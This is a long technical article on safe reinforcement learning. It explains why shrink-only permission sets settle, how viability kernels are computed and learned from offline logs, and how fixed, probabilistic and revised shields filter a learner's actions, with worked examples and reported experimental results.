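# Permission sets that only shrink, as a way to stabilize safe learning agents

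## What a shrink-only permission set is and why it settles

In reinforcement learning, a program learns what to do by trying actions and collecting rewards, but some actions can do damage, such as breaking a robot. One family of safety schemes gives the program a permission set, the list of actions it may take, and removes actions that look dangerous. Some of these schemes are shrink-only, meaning that a removed action is never restored, even if it was removed by mistake. If the list starts with finitely many actions, it must eventually stop changing, and from then on the program has a fixed problem to learn.

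### States, actions and Q-learning

Suppose a robot moves around a floor with ten locations, and its current location is its state. At each step it picks one of four actions (north, south, east, west), moves to a next state, which may be partly random if the wheels slip, and receives a numerical reward. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there, this is a Markov decision process. The robot's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In computer security, "policy" means a list of what is permitted, which we call a permission rule list here.

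A good policy collects a lot of reward over the long run, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, ten points two steps away count as 8.1.

Q-learning is a simple way to find such a policy without a map of the floor. The learner keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it adjusts one entry:

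Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions b available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the true optimal values with probability 1 under three conditions. Rewards must be bounded. The learning rates for each pair must have an infinite sum, while their squares have a finite sum (as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on). The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this last condition is strong, but no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) covers any way of choosing actions that meets the conditions.

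The theorem also assumes that the problem stays the same throughout. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the averaged form of the update is a contraction, meaning that it pulls any two tables closer together, so there is exactly one table for the learner to converge to. Changing the list of actions generally changes that table. Watkins and Dayan note that their proof extends to lists that differ from state to state. That extension does not cover lists that change over time.

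### The settling argument

Write Pₜ(s) for the set of actions the agent may take in state s at step t. The shrink-only rule is

Pₜ₊₁(s) ⊆ Pₜ(s) for every state s and every step t.

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, run Q-learning with permission sets that only shrink. Every state starts with all actions permitted. When the agent learns from experience that an action can lead to damage, the algorithm deletes that action from the state's set and never adds it back.

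With |S| states and |A| actions, there are at most |S| × |A| permitted state-action pairs at the start, which is 40 for the robot. Each removal lowers the count by one, nothing raises it, and it cannot fall below zero. So at most 40 removals can occur, however long the robot runs and whatever triggers them. (If the designer requires every location to keep at least one action, the limit is 30.) There must therefore be a last removal, at some step T.

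After step T, the robot faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the same floor and rewards but shorter lists of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) similarly treats a fixed safety filter as transforming the original process into one without the unsafe actions. The convergence theorem applies to the new process whatever values the table holds at step T, because it allows any starting values. The learning-rate conditions also hold, because a sum that diverges still diverges after losing finitely many terms. The learner must take the maximum over permitted actions only and keep trying every remaining state-action pair.

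The argument is complicated by the fact that nobody can tell at step T that no further removal will follow, and looking only at the runs where none does might select for unusual random outcomes. But the robot has only 2⁴⁰ possible permission tables and T is a whole number, so there are countably many combinations of table and step. For each combination, a learner that kept that table from that step onward would converge with probability one. Countably many zero-probability failures together still have probability zero, so the real learner converges with probability one, whichever table it ends up with.

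Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, use the core of this argument for a learner that eliminates useless commands in text games. If the learner plays the eliminated actions only finitely often, then after some finite time it never plays them again, and from then on the original process and the reduced one are equivalent. Their statistical test adds a guarantee that shrinking alone does not provide: with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ the designer picks, it removes only actions that no optimal policy would use, so the reduced problem has the same optimal values as the original.

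If a permission can be restored after it is withdrawn, there is no limit on how many times it can flip. Suppose the robot may enter a narrow aisle whenever its estimated collision risk is under 5%, and the estimate wobbles between 4.9% and 5.1%. If entering the aisle is worth 10 and the best alternative is worth 4, the target for the previous move jumps between 9 and 3.6, and the table entry keeps changing to follow it. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a set that can behave this way. An action is admissible if its estimated cost is under a threshold, which tightens when a monitored quantity rises above 1 and loosens when it falls back. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a more general form of this hazard, in approximate learning methods whose policies oscillate because the estimates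 straddle a boundary between regions that call for different policies, with no guarantee that any policy in the cycle is a good one.

Permissions that switch on and off do not always prevent learning from settling. Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, show that Q-learning is sound when the available actions vary at random, provided that a process outside the learner draws them. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, give convergence guarantees for a safety filter that re-estimates its safe set throughout learning. This is plausible because an estimate that converges to a value clear of the threshold can cross it only finitely many times. The shrink-only rule is one of several ways to get a fixed problem. Its advantage is that the limit on the number of permission changes holds without any assumption about the quality of the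 estimates.

### Enforcing the restriction

In the argument above, the learner chooses only from its permitted actions, a method called masking. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares masking with two alternatives. In action replacement, the learner may propose any action, and a separate component replaces a forbidden proposal with a permitted action, either a random one or the output of a failsafe controller. In action projection, the component substitutes the permitted action nearest to the proposed one, such as the closest safe steering angle. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and there may not be a sensible one for actions like "north" and "east".

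The problem also settles in all of these cases, as long as the replacement rule does not keep changing after the last removal. If the robot proposes a forbidden "east" and the component always responds by the same rule, then "east" is just an action with a different effect, and the robot can learn its value like any other.

The methods differ in what the learner experiences. Projection moves every forbidden action to the edge of the permitted range, so the learner explores the edge far more than the middle. With replacement or projection, the designer must also decide whether to credit the reward to the proposed action or the executed one. In experiments on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and that adding a penalty for triggering the safety component improved performance further.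 They computed their safe sets in advance, so the ranking may not hold while a set is still shrinking.

### Where the argument stops

The forty removals could be spread over any length of time. An action that causes damage once in a million tries will take a million tries, on average, to cause any. Bounding the time requires extra assumptions. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min et al., 2021) derives a bound for a learner that can sample at will any pair it has not yet excluded. The bound on the expected time to find every unsafe pair grows in proportion to (L + 1) |S| |A| log(|S| |A| + 1) / ρ, where ρ is a lower limit on the non-zero transition probabilities and L is the longest delay, in steps, before an unsafe action shows its damage. For the ten-location robot, with ρ = 0.1 and L = 3, this comes to several thousand samples. A robot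 that has to drive to a location before it can test anything there cannot sample at will, so the bound does not apply to it. After the last removal, the learner still needs time to learn. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) derives convergence rates for learners that mostly take the best-looking action and sometimes a random one, as practitioners usually have them do.

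When the permission set stops shrinking, the learner can be left solving the wrong problem. Suppose the robot's charger is worth ten points and is three moves away, but a mistaken removal closes that route and leaves a seven-move detour. The learner will reliably converge on a start value of 5.3, although 8.1 was available.

Removing actions can make some states unreachable. If the robot loses the only action that leads through a door, it stops visiting the states behind the door, and their table entries keep their last values. The values for the part of the floor that the robot keeps visiting still converge, provided it keeps trying every permitted action there, because they no longer depend on the values elsewhere.

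A state may also have no permitted actions left. In the 2020 algorithm of Castellano and colleagues, a learner that reaches such a state ends the episode and records damage, which marks the action that led there as unsafe. That action is then removed too, which can leave the previous state with no permitted actions, and the process can continue backwards from state to state. These further removals are useful if the original ones were right. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) is more cautious about discarding an action because another looks better. It does so only if a replacement remains, and it keeps any action whose case is unresolved. It tests safety separately, and if every action at some position fails that test, the conclusion is that no safe policy exists.

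The counting argument fails when actions are continuous. Suppose the robot may steer anywhere from 0 to 30 degrees, and each removal cuts half of the range above 10. The upper limit drops to 20, then 15, then 12.5, and never stops moving, although the sets do converge to the range from 0 to 10 degrees. In other cases the limit is empty. If the permitted angles are those strictly between 0 and 1, then strictly between 0 and 1/2, then strictly between 0 and 1/3, and so on, each set has members but no angle belongs to all of them. Nested non-empty sets always have a point in common if they are compact, which for a range of angles means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints. Even then, the removals may never stop.

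### Two kinds of error

A false exclusion forbids a safe action or rules out a safe state, while a false retention continues to permit an unsafe one. Under a shrink-only rule, the designer can correct a false retention at any later step by removing the action, but cannot correct a false exclusion. As long as the facts about safety stay the same, the number of false retentions cannot increase and the number of false exclusions cannot decrease.

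The evidence is lopsided in the same way, because a learner may keep trying an action it wrongly kept, and so keep collecting data about it, but it never retries an action it has excluded. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019), on learning from an environment that rejects forbidden actions, notes that removing a valid action can damage the policy irreversibly and recommends slightly adjusting the value of a suspect action instead.

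Small error rates also add up. If a test wrongly removes each safe action with probability 5%, and there are 20 safe actions, the expected loss is one action, and the chance of losing at least one is about 64% if the errors are independent. To limit this, Zahavy and colleagues divide their total error allowance δ among the actions. This makes the test for each action stricter, so unsafe actions take longer to remove.

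Krasowski and colleagues study systems that avoid false retention, meaning they never keep an unsafe action in the approved set. A verifier approves an action only if it can prove the action safe, so the set may omit some safe actions. The proof requires a model that covers everything the real system might do, and the method can't be used without one.

All of this assumes that the environment doesn't change. If the robot loses permission to go east because of a spill, it is still forbidden to go east after somebody mops the floor, so a removal that was correct becomes a false exclusion.

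### When the shrinking happens

Some permission sets shrink during a computation, before the agent does anything. The program starts with all the states, deletes those from which it cannot guarantee safety, and repeats until it finds no more to delete. In the standard case, the remaining states form the viability kernel, the set of states from which some sequence of actions keeps the system safe forever. Each deletion is deduced from a model, so if the model turns out to be wrong, the engineer can correct false exclusions by fixing it and rerunning the program from the full set.

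Shrinking the permission set during learning is the harder case, and the settling argument matters most there. Removals are based on data that the agent itself gathers, which is often noisy, and each removal changes both the problem and the data gathered afterward. Safe-set expansion does the opposite, starting with a few actions known to be safe and permitting more as evidence accumulates.

An agent's permissions may also narrow during authorized use. For example, a software assistant may start a task with access to files and email and lose some of that access as the task proceeds. If the assistant isn't learning, convergence is irrelevant, and the purpose of removing permissions is to limit the harm it could do. Such a system can have a reset boundary, such as a new task or an explicit approval, at which removed permissions may return. The limit on removals then applies between resets,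 not over the agent's lifetime. Revocation, in which an operator withdraws a permission from an agent already in use, can be reversed even within a task. For example, an operator who cuts off email access in the morning can restore it after lunch.

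## Computing the states from which safety can be maintained

A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. A designer therefore has to forbid both the actions that cause a crash on the next step and the earlier actions that lead to states where a crash is unavoidable. This requires working out which states those are.

Viability theory is the branch of mathematics for computing the states from which safety can be maintained. Its central object is the viability kernel, which Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced at a meeting in 1985, as Aubin and Frankowska recount in *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* (1995). Problems in economics and biology motivated the idea.

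### The kernel and the actions it permits

Let K₀ be the set of states without damage. *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) contrasts viability, which requires only one path from a state to stay in K₀ forever, with invariance, which requires every path to stay. The states that satisfy the viability condition form the viability kernel of K₀. A car parked at a wall is in the kernel because the driver can leave it there, but K₀ is not invariant because the driver can also accelerate into the wall.

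A permission set closes this gap. In *Viability and Capturability*, Aubin et al. (2011) define the regulation map, which lists, for each state in the kernel, the actions that lead to another state in the kernel. They prove that an agent restricted to these actions stays safe whichever of them it picks. They also prove that no larger list would work, because any other action leads out of the kernel, and from there, by definition, no path stays safe forever. So if the model is right, the map contains no false exclusions or false retentions.

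An agent inside the kernel stays safe when more actions are removed from its list, even by mistake, as long as every state in the kernel still has at least one action. Aubin et al. prove this for systems that move in discrete steps, and warn that it can fail in continuous time.

### Shrinking towards the kernel

Write Pre(K) for the states that have at least one action leading into K. The program that computes the kernel starts with K₀ and deletes states by the recursion

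K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k)

K_k contains the states from which the agent can avoid damage for the next k steps. Patrick Saint-Pierre turned this into a numerical method in *Approximation of the viability kernel* (1994).

Suppose a car is at distance d from a wall, where d is a whole number from 0 to 5, and has a whole-number speed v from 0 to 3. At each step the driver changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, keeping it between 0 and 3. The car then moves forward by its new speed. If d falls below 0, the car has crashed. There are 6 × 4 = 24 undamaged states (d, v).

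| Round | States removed | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | | 24 |
| 1 | (0,2), (0,3), (1,3) | Even braking causes a crash | 21 |
| 2 | (2,3) | Braking leads to (0,2), and any other action causes a crash | 20 |
| 3 | none | Every state has an action that stays in the set | 20 |

Round 1 removes (1,3), because even if the car brakes to speed 2, it goes from distance 1 to −1. The state (2,3) remains after this round, because braking takes the car to (0,2), which is undamaged. But round 1 also removes (0,2), so round 2 removes (2,3). The state (3,3) is never removed, because the car can brake to (1,2), then (0,1), then (0,0), and stay stopped at the wall.

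A direct calculation gives the same answer. A car that brakes as hard as it can from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 before it stops, which is 0, 1 and 3 for speeds 1, 2 and 3. The 20 remaining states are exactly those where d is at least v(v − 1)/2.

The regulation map follows immediately. At (5,2) the driver may brake or hold speed, but accelerating would lead to (2,3), from which a crash is inevitable two steps later. At (5,3) the driver must brake, even though the wall is five units away. Across the 20 states, the map permits 42 of the 60 state-action pairs.

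### When the sets converge

Each set contains the next, because taking an intersection can only remove states. With 24 states, the removals must end, for the same reason that a finite permission set settles. Once a round removes nothing, no later round will either, and *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) notes that the remaining set is the kernel. It contains no hopeless states, because every state in it has an action that leads to a state in the set, so the car can continue indefinitely. It also includes every kernel state, because each one has an action that leads to a kernel state, so no round removes any of them.

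With infinitely many states or actions, the sets are still nested, but their limit may include states outside the kernel. For example, suppose a junction has corridors numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where corridor n ends in a crash after n steps. For any number of steps, the agent can choose a longer corridor, so no round removes the junction. But the agent eventually crashes whichever corridor it chooses, so the junction isn't in the kernel.

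Some continuity conditions rule this out. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case*, assume that K₀ is compact (closed and bounded) and that the set of possible next states varies suitably with the current state. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for random transitions that requires K₀ to be closed, the set of actions to be compact, and the transition probabilities to vary continuously with state and action. If a state survives every round, the sets of actions that lead from it into K₁, K₂, and so on are nested, non-empty, and compact, so at least one action belongs to all of them and leads into every K_k. The junction violates the compactness condition because it has infinitely many corridors.

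With random transitions, Wang and Zhang count a state in Pre(K) only if some action leads into K with probability one. Under this very strict condition, if the car's brakes have any chance of failing on each step, the kernel falls from 20 states to the 6 in which the car is already stationary, because from any other state an unbroken run of brake failures would take the car into the wall.

The sets may converge to the kernel without ever reaching it. Aubin et al. show that the Cantor set is a viability kernel. The state is a number x between 0 and 1, the agent can move to 3x or to 3(1 − x), and leaving the interval counts as damage. From any number strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, both moves leave the interval, so round 1 deletes the middle third. Each later round deletes the middle third of every remaining piece, and the process never ends. After ten rounds, the surviving pieces cover about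 1.7% of the interval, but from almost every number in them the agent still cannot avoid eventually leaving the interval, because the kernel has length zero.

An engineer who stops the recursion early therefore gets a set that includes some unsafe states. To be certain of avoiding this, the engineer can look for a set in which every state has an action that stays inside the set. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* explains that any such set lies within the kernel. The six states with speed 0 form such a set, so they are safe, but a car confined to them never moves.

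Real cars have continuous positions and speeds, and a computer cannot carry out the recursion on arbitrary sets. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) therefore uses a finite grid of states, on which the recursion stops after finitely many rounds. The next state usually falls between grid points, so Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre enlarge the set of possible next states until it always includes a grid point. The enlarged set can include states slightly beyond the car's reach, so, as *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) points out, the computed set generally includes some states outside the true kernel. The share of such states falls as the grid gets finer.

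Finer grids need more memory and computation. With 100 points in each dimension, two dimensions need 10,000 points and five need 10 billion. Aubin et al. say that grids become difficult to use in practice above four or five dimensions. The alternative, simulating paths from each starting state, needs less memory but much more time, and no finite simulation can confirm that a path stays safe forever.

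### How one wrong exclusion spreads

Suppose now that the program wrongly deletes (0,0), the car standing at the wall. Perhaps a sensor reports contact as a collision. Rerunning the recursion on the other 19 kernel states gives:

| Round | States removed | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0,0) | Mistake | 19 |
| 1 | (0,1) | Braking leads to (0,0), and any other action causes a crash | 18 |
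| 2 | (1,2) | Braking leads to (0,1), and any other action causes a crash | 17 |
| 3 | (3,3) | Braking leads to (1,2), and any other action leads to (0,3) | 16 |
| 4 | none | Every state has an action that stays in the set | 16 |

A single error removed four states from the safe set. The recursion worked correctly in every later round, but it had no way to detect that (0,0) was safe, and without (0,0) the other three states have no action that keeps the car in the set. The surviving states also lose four permitted actions in total. For example, a car at (3,2) could previously hold its speed and move to (1,2), but now it has to brake.

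The remaining 16 states are the kernel for a wall one unit closer. The car is still safe, but it can never use the last unit of road. If its task is to deliver something to the wall, it no longer can.

A false exclusion spreads only when it takes away another state's last action leading into the set. If the program wrongly deletes (2,1) instead, no other state is removed, because every state that could move there has an alternative. False exclusions are dangerous when other states depend on the excluded state, such as a place to stop, and states with few permitted actions are most at risk. In the original kernel, (0,1), (1,2) and (3,3) each had exactly one.

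A state kept by mistake can still be removed in a later round. Suppose that round 1 of the original computation wrongly keeps (0,2), leaving 22 states. In round 2 the program tests (0,2) again and removes it, but keeps (2,3) because (0,2) was in the set when the round began. In round 3 it removes (2,3) and reaches the correct 20 states, one round late. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) gives a general result of this kind for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes a function whose sign marks each state as safe or unsafe. If the computation starts by overestimating which states are safe, it still converges to the kernel.

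The correction depends on later rounds testing the state accurately. If the model is wrong about (0,2) in every round, (0,2) will stay in the set forever, whereas an error in a single round is enough to exclude a state wrongly.

### Learning the recursion from recorded data

The calculations so far assume that the engineer knows how the car responds to each action. Often the engineer has only a log of past driving. Learning from a fixed log, without trying anything new, is called offline reinforcement learning. It is attractive for safety because the learner can't crash the car during training, but it also can't return to a state to check whether it was really unsafe.

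In a November 2026 paper, Wang and Zhang run the recursion on such a log, a method they call Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL). Each round, or layer, labels each recorded transition 1 if it caused no violation and its next state belongs to the previous layer's set, and 0 otherwise. A neural network then learns to predict the label from the starting state. The older *Approximating Viability Kernels With Support Vector Machines* also trains a classifier at every round, and gives conditions that the classifier must meet for the sets to converge to the kernel.

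The exact recursion counts a state as viable if at least one action works, but a log only shows how often the recorded driver's actions worked. At (0,1) the only safe action is to brake, so if the driver chose among the three actions at random, a third of the transitions from (0,1) have the label 1. MoViL keeps a state if the estimated share of successful transitions is at least a threshold, p_min, which Wang and Zhang set at 0.1.

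The method weights positive labels much more heavily than negative ones, 0.995 to 0.005, to help the network detect rare successes. This inflates the network's scores, so a state with a true success rate of 10% gets a score of about 0.96. A calibration step on separate data converts the score back into a probability before the method applies the threshold.

Wang and Zhang recognise the danger in the car example. Their recursion also never restores a wrongly excluded state, and the error can spread to the states that lead to it.

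Their remedy is to protect states for which the log itself contains evidence of safety. If a recorded trajectory continues from a state for at least k steps without a violation, that state is a witness at layer k. Writing W_k for the set of witnesses and p̂_k(s) for the estimated success rate at state s, the update is

K̂_k = (K̂_{k−1} ∩ {s : p̂_k(s) ≥ p_min}) ∪ W_k

Adding witnesses back with a union is consistent with the shrink-only rule. A state with k safe steps ahead of it also has k − 1, so every witness at layer k was a witness at layer k − 1 and was already in the previous set. The union therefore stops the network from removing witnesses without readmitting any state removed earlier.

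Suppose the log includes a car that brakes from (3,3) through (1,2) and (0,1) to (0,0) and then stands at the wall for twenty steps. All four states are witnesses for at least twenty layers. If the network misclassifies (0,0) in the first layer, the state still stays in the set, so the transitions leading to it keep their positive labels and the chain of removals never starts. If no car in the log stops at the wall, the same error can remove (0,0) from the set.

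The protection also lasts only as long as the recorded trajectory. In one of Wang and Zhang's experiments, no trajectory is longer than 64 steps. A state recorded at step 50 therefore has at most 14 steps of evidence after it, and from layer 15 onward it depends on the network's estimate like any other state. The evidence is conclusive only if transitions are deterministic, because in a random environment the recorded driver might have stayed safe by luck.

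### The recovery theorem

Wang and Zhang prove that under certain conditions the learned set is neither too large nor too small. Take a set C of undamaged states such that, from every state in C, the recorded behaviour has a probability of at least α of moving safely to another state in C. Suppose that the estimated success rates are never too low by more than ε₋ or too high by more than ε₊, and that

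ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋

Then every learned set K̂_k contains C and lies within the true K_k, so in the limit the learned set lies between C and the viability kernel. If the kernel itself can serve as C, the method recovers it exactly. The theorem also requires deterministic transitions and the continuity conditions under which the exact recursion converges.

Each half of the inequality handles one kind of error. A state with no witness and no action leading into the previous set has a true success rate of zero. Its estimate is therefore at most ε₊, which is below the threshold, so the state is removed. A state in C has a true success rate of at least α, so its estimate is at least α − ε₋, which meets the threshold, and the state is kept.

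In the car example, a log of random driving gives α = 1/3 for the whole kernel, because some states have only one safe action out of three. With p_min = 0.1, the estimates could be almost 0.1 too high or 0.23 too low without affecting the result. But if the log comes from a reckless driver who brakes at (0,1) only 5% of the time, even a perfect estimate is below the threshold. Unless (0,1) is a witness, it is then removed, and (1,2) and (3,3) are removed as a result. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that states are kept if the recorded driver acted safely in them often enough.

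The error bounds are the hardest condition to verify. They have to hold in every layer and at every state still in the set, whereas testing a neural network on held-out data mostly measures its average accuracy. A network that is right about 99% of states could still be wrong about the one place to stop. This is why the witnesses are useful in practice, since no state in C would need protecting if the bounds held.

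### What the experiments found

Wang and Zhang first tested MoViL on a Dubins car, a simplified vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer, which had to avoid a circular obstacle. Because the problem has three dimensions (two for position and one for heading), they could compute a reference set on a grid of 91 × 91 × 40 points and compare the learned sets with it. MoViL learned from 200,000 recorded transitions. They compared MoViL with FISOR, an earlier offline method that learns a discounted safety score, and FVI, which is given the car's equations of motion. The overlap in the table is the number of states in both the learned and reference sets, divided by the number in at least one of them.

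| Method | Overlap with reference | Safe states wrongly excluded | Unsafe states wrongly kept | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.62% | 0.42% | 46 s |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.91% | 0.21% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 5.52% | 0.00% | 84 s |

MoViL wrongly excluded about a ninth as many safe states as FISOR did, but FISOR kept no unsafe states. Which is better depends on how bad a crash is compared with a lost opportunity. For a vehicle with people in it, I would not assume that MoViL's 0.42% rate of keeping unsafe states is acceptable.

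The errors changed over the layers much as the theory suggests. The share of unsafe states in the set started high and fell sharply, while the share of safe states outside it stayed low. The average overlap passed 99% at the eighth layer, and the three runs stopped after 20 to 23 layers.

The second test used 17 simulated tasks: eight in which balls, cars, drones and ant-like robots run or circle, and nine in which a car drives through traffic. After the recursion finishes, two further networks estimate whether each action leads to a state in the learned set. A separate policy, trained to imitate the best low-cost trajectories, proposes an action. If both networks score it at 0.99 or higher, the agent executes it. Otherwise the agent takes whichever of ten candidate actions has the lowest predicted cost. That replacement does not have to pass the safety test, so the agent can still leave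 the learned set.

MoViL stayed within the cost limit on all 17 tasks and had the lowest average cost of the seven methods compared. On a scale where 1 is the limit, its average cost was 0.04 on the robot tasks and 0.03 on the driving tasks. GSCO, which also met the limit on every task, had average costs of 0.07 and 0.15, and its average rewards were lower than MoViL's in both groups. Some methods got higher rewards by taking more risk. For example, LSPC had an average reward of 0.71 on the driving tasks, against 0.58 for MoViL, but its average cost was 1.09. CPQ met the limit on every driving task, but its reward was negative on all of them.

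Wang and Zhang also repeated the eight robot tasks without the witness protection. The average reward fell, as one would expect if the method was now excluding safe states and making the agent too cautious. The average cost rose, which is more surprising because it is less obvious why excessive caution would make an agent less safe.

A likely reason is the replacement rule. When the learned set wrongly omits safe states, more of the policy's proposals fail the test, and the agent more often falls back on the action with the lowest predicted cost. In another experiment on the same tasks, Wang and Zhang had the agent always choose that action, and it earned much less reward and incurred higher costs than the full method. So wrongly excluding a safe state can replace a good action with a worse one, and the harm depends on the fallback action.

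Varying the threshold p_min produced a similar pattern on one task where a drone flies in a circle. Raising the threshold from 0.005 to 0.2 made the method stricter about which states it kept, and both cost and reward fell. At 0.3, reward fell further but cost rose again.

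## Shields that filter a learner's actions, and shields that are revised

Once an engineer has worked out which states are safe, a shield keeps the learner inside them by checking each action before it takes effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* explains how to build a shield from a written safety specification and a rough model of the environment, whatever algorithm the learner uses. If the model is wrong, the engineer can revise the shield to restore actions it wrongly forbade, but each revision changes the problem the learner has been solving.

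### Building a shield

Suppose a learner controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, each valve setting must last at least three seconds.

The designer first writes these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The overflow rule is G(level < 100), and one of the valve rules is

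G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

Under this rule, whenever the valve closes, it must stay closed for two more steps. A program turns the rules into an automaton, which tracks how long the valve has been in its current setting and enters an error state if the learner breaks a rule.

Next, the designer writes an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states. It can leave out the heater and all the probabilities, but it must allow for everything the real tank might do.

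The program then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the environment and the system. On each turn, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the system picks an action. The system loses if the automaton reaches the error state. The game for the tank has 602 states. Its winning region contains the states from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. A program can find this region with a modified kernel recursion. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each round removes any state from which the environment can force a move into an error state or a removed one.

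The shield permits an action only if the action is certain to lead to a state in the winning region. Opening the valve commits the tank to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

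### Lists, corrections and minimal interference

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from (masking) or replace the unsafe actions it chooses (action replacement). Action replacement also works with a policy that has finished training. The learner can submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. But the learner may never learn to avoid unsafe actions by itself, so the shield has to stay on after training.

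Both kinds of shield are minimally interfering, meaning that they forbid an action only when necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* proves that for every forbidden action, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and all observations so far, in which the action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next.

So the shield makes no false exclusions if the abstraction is all we know, but it may make some in the real tank. If the inflow never actually exceeds 1 litre per second, opening the valve is safe up to 96 litres, and the shield is wrong to forbid it at 94, 95 and 96. The opposite error occurs if the tank does something the abstraction rules out, such as filling at 3 litres per second. No strategy can be expected to work outside the model, so the construction counts any such observation as a win for the system, and the shield permits every action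 from then on.

### Why a fixed shield is not a shrink-only rule

The learner cannot open a closed valve at 95 litres, but it can once the level falls to 90. Its permissions change with the state, while the rule that assigns a list of permitted actions to each state stays fixed. In the notation used earlier, Pₜ₊₁(s) = Pₜ(s) for every state s. This satisfies the subset condition trivially, because nothing is ever removed from any state's list.

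The learner therefore has a fixed problem from the first step, whereas under a shrink-only rule the problem becomes fixed only after the last removal. But the learner must observe the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve has been open. Otherwise the same action at 50 litres would be available at some times and not at others, and nothing the learner observes would explain the difference.

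A fixed shield can also speed up learning. In the tank experiment, learners with and without a shield all found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. Building the shield took less than a second. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the modelling for a family of grid worlds and gives the learner a mask at every training step that marks each action as allowed or blocked.

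### Allowing some risk

Sometimes no action is completely safe. A delivery drone may always have some chance of being blown into a building. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore proposes a shield that blocks an action only if the action raises the probability of a violation too far above the lowest achievable value. The designer can change this threshold while the learner is running.

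*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests a similar rule on a simulated drone, which has a 5% chance of being displaced by wind in each cell. The shield permits an action if the drone could then keep its crash risk over the next 20 steps below a limit. With a limit of 3% or 5%, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with a limit of zero or no shield. With a limit of zero, it took a long detour around a building.

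This rule can fail because it assumes the agent will be careful later. Suppose the limit is 10% and each shortcut carries a 6% risk. The shield permits the first shortcut because the agent could avoid risk from then on. It permits another at the next step for the same reason. After four shortcuts, the total risk is 1 − 0.94⁴, or about 22%.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this can't be fully fixed. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to one of two rooms. Each room offers a safe action and one that always causes damage, and the designer accepts a 50% chance of damage overall. A robot that takes the damaging action in only one of the rooms, whichever it is, stays within the limit. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable policy must therefore permit the damaging action in both rooms, since it sees only the room the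 robot is in. But then a robot can follow a policy of taking the damaging action in both rooms, which causes damage every time.

For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environments have no shield that both guarantees the limit and permits every acceptable policy. When the limit is zero, an ordinary shield does both.

Heck and colleagues' compromise is a saturated shield, which guarantees that risk stays within the limit and could not permit another policy without breaking that guarantee. In the example, it could permit the damaging action in one room but not the other. They work toward such a shield by starting with only the safest actions. After each episode, they add the choices the agent proposed if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit.

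This permission set only grows, but it can still make an early choice permanent. If the robot first proposes the damaging action in the first room, that uses up the whole allowance, even if taking the same risk in the second room would have been more useful.

The timing of the updates also matters. Suppose the shield updates during an episode, as soon as the robot proposes an action. Whichever room the coin sends the robot to, the shield then permits the damaging action there. Either updated shield is safe on its own because it stays within the limit, but the robot causes damage whichever way the coin lands. Updating between episodes avoids this.

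In one experiment, Heck and colleagues tested shields on a drone trained to deliver packages without regard for safety, with a 20% limit on the probability of reaching a bad state:

| Shield | Probability of reaching a bad state | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Zero-risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| Threshold on each action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Updated between episodes | 16.0% | 53.8% |
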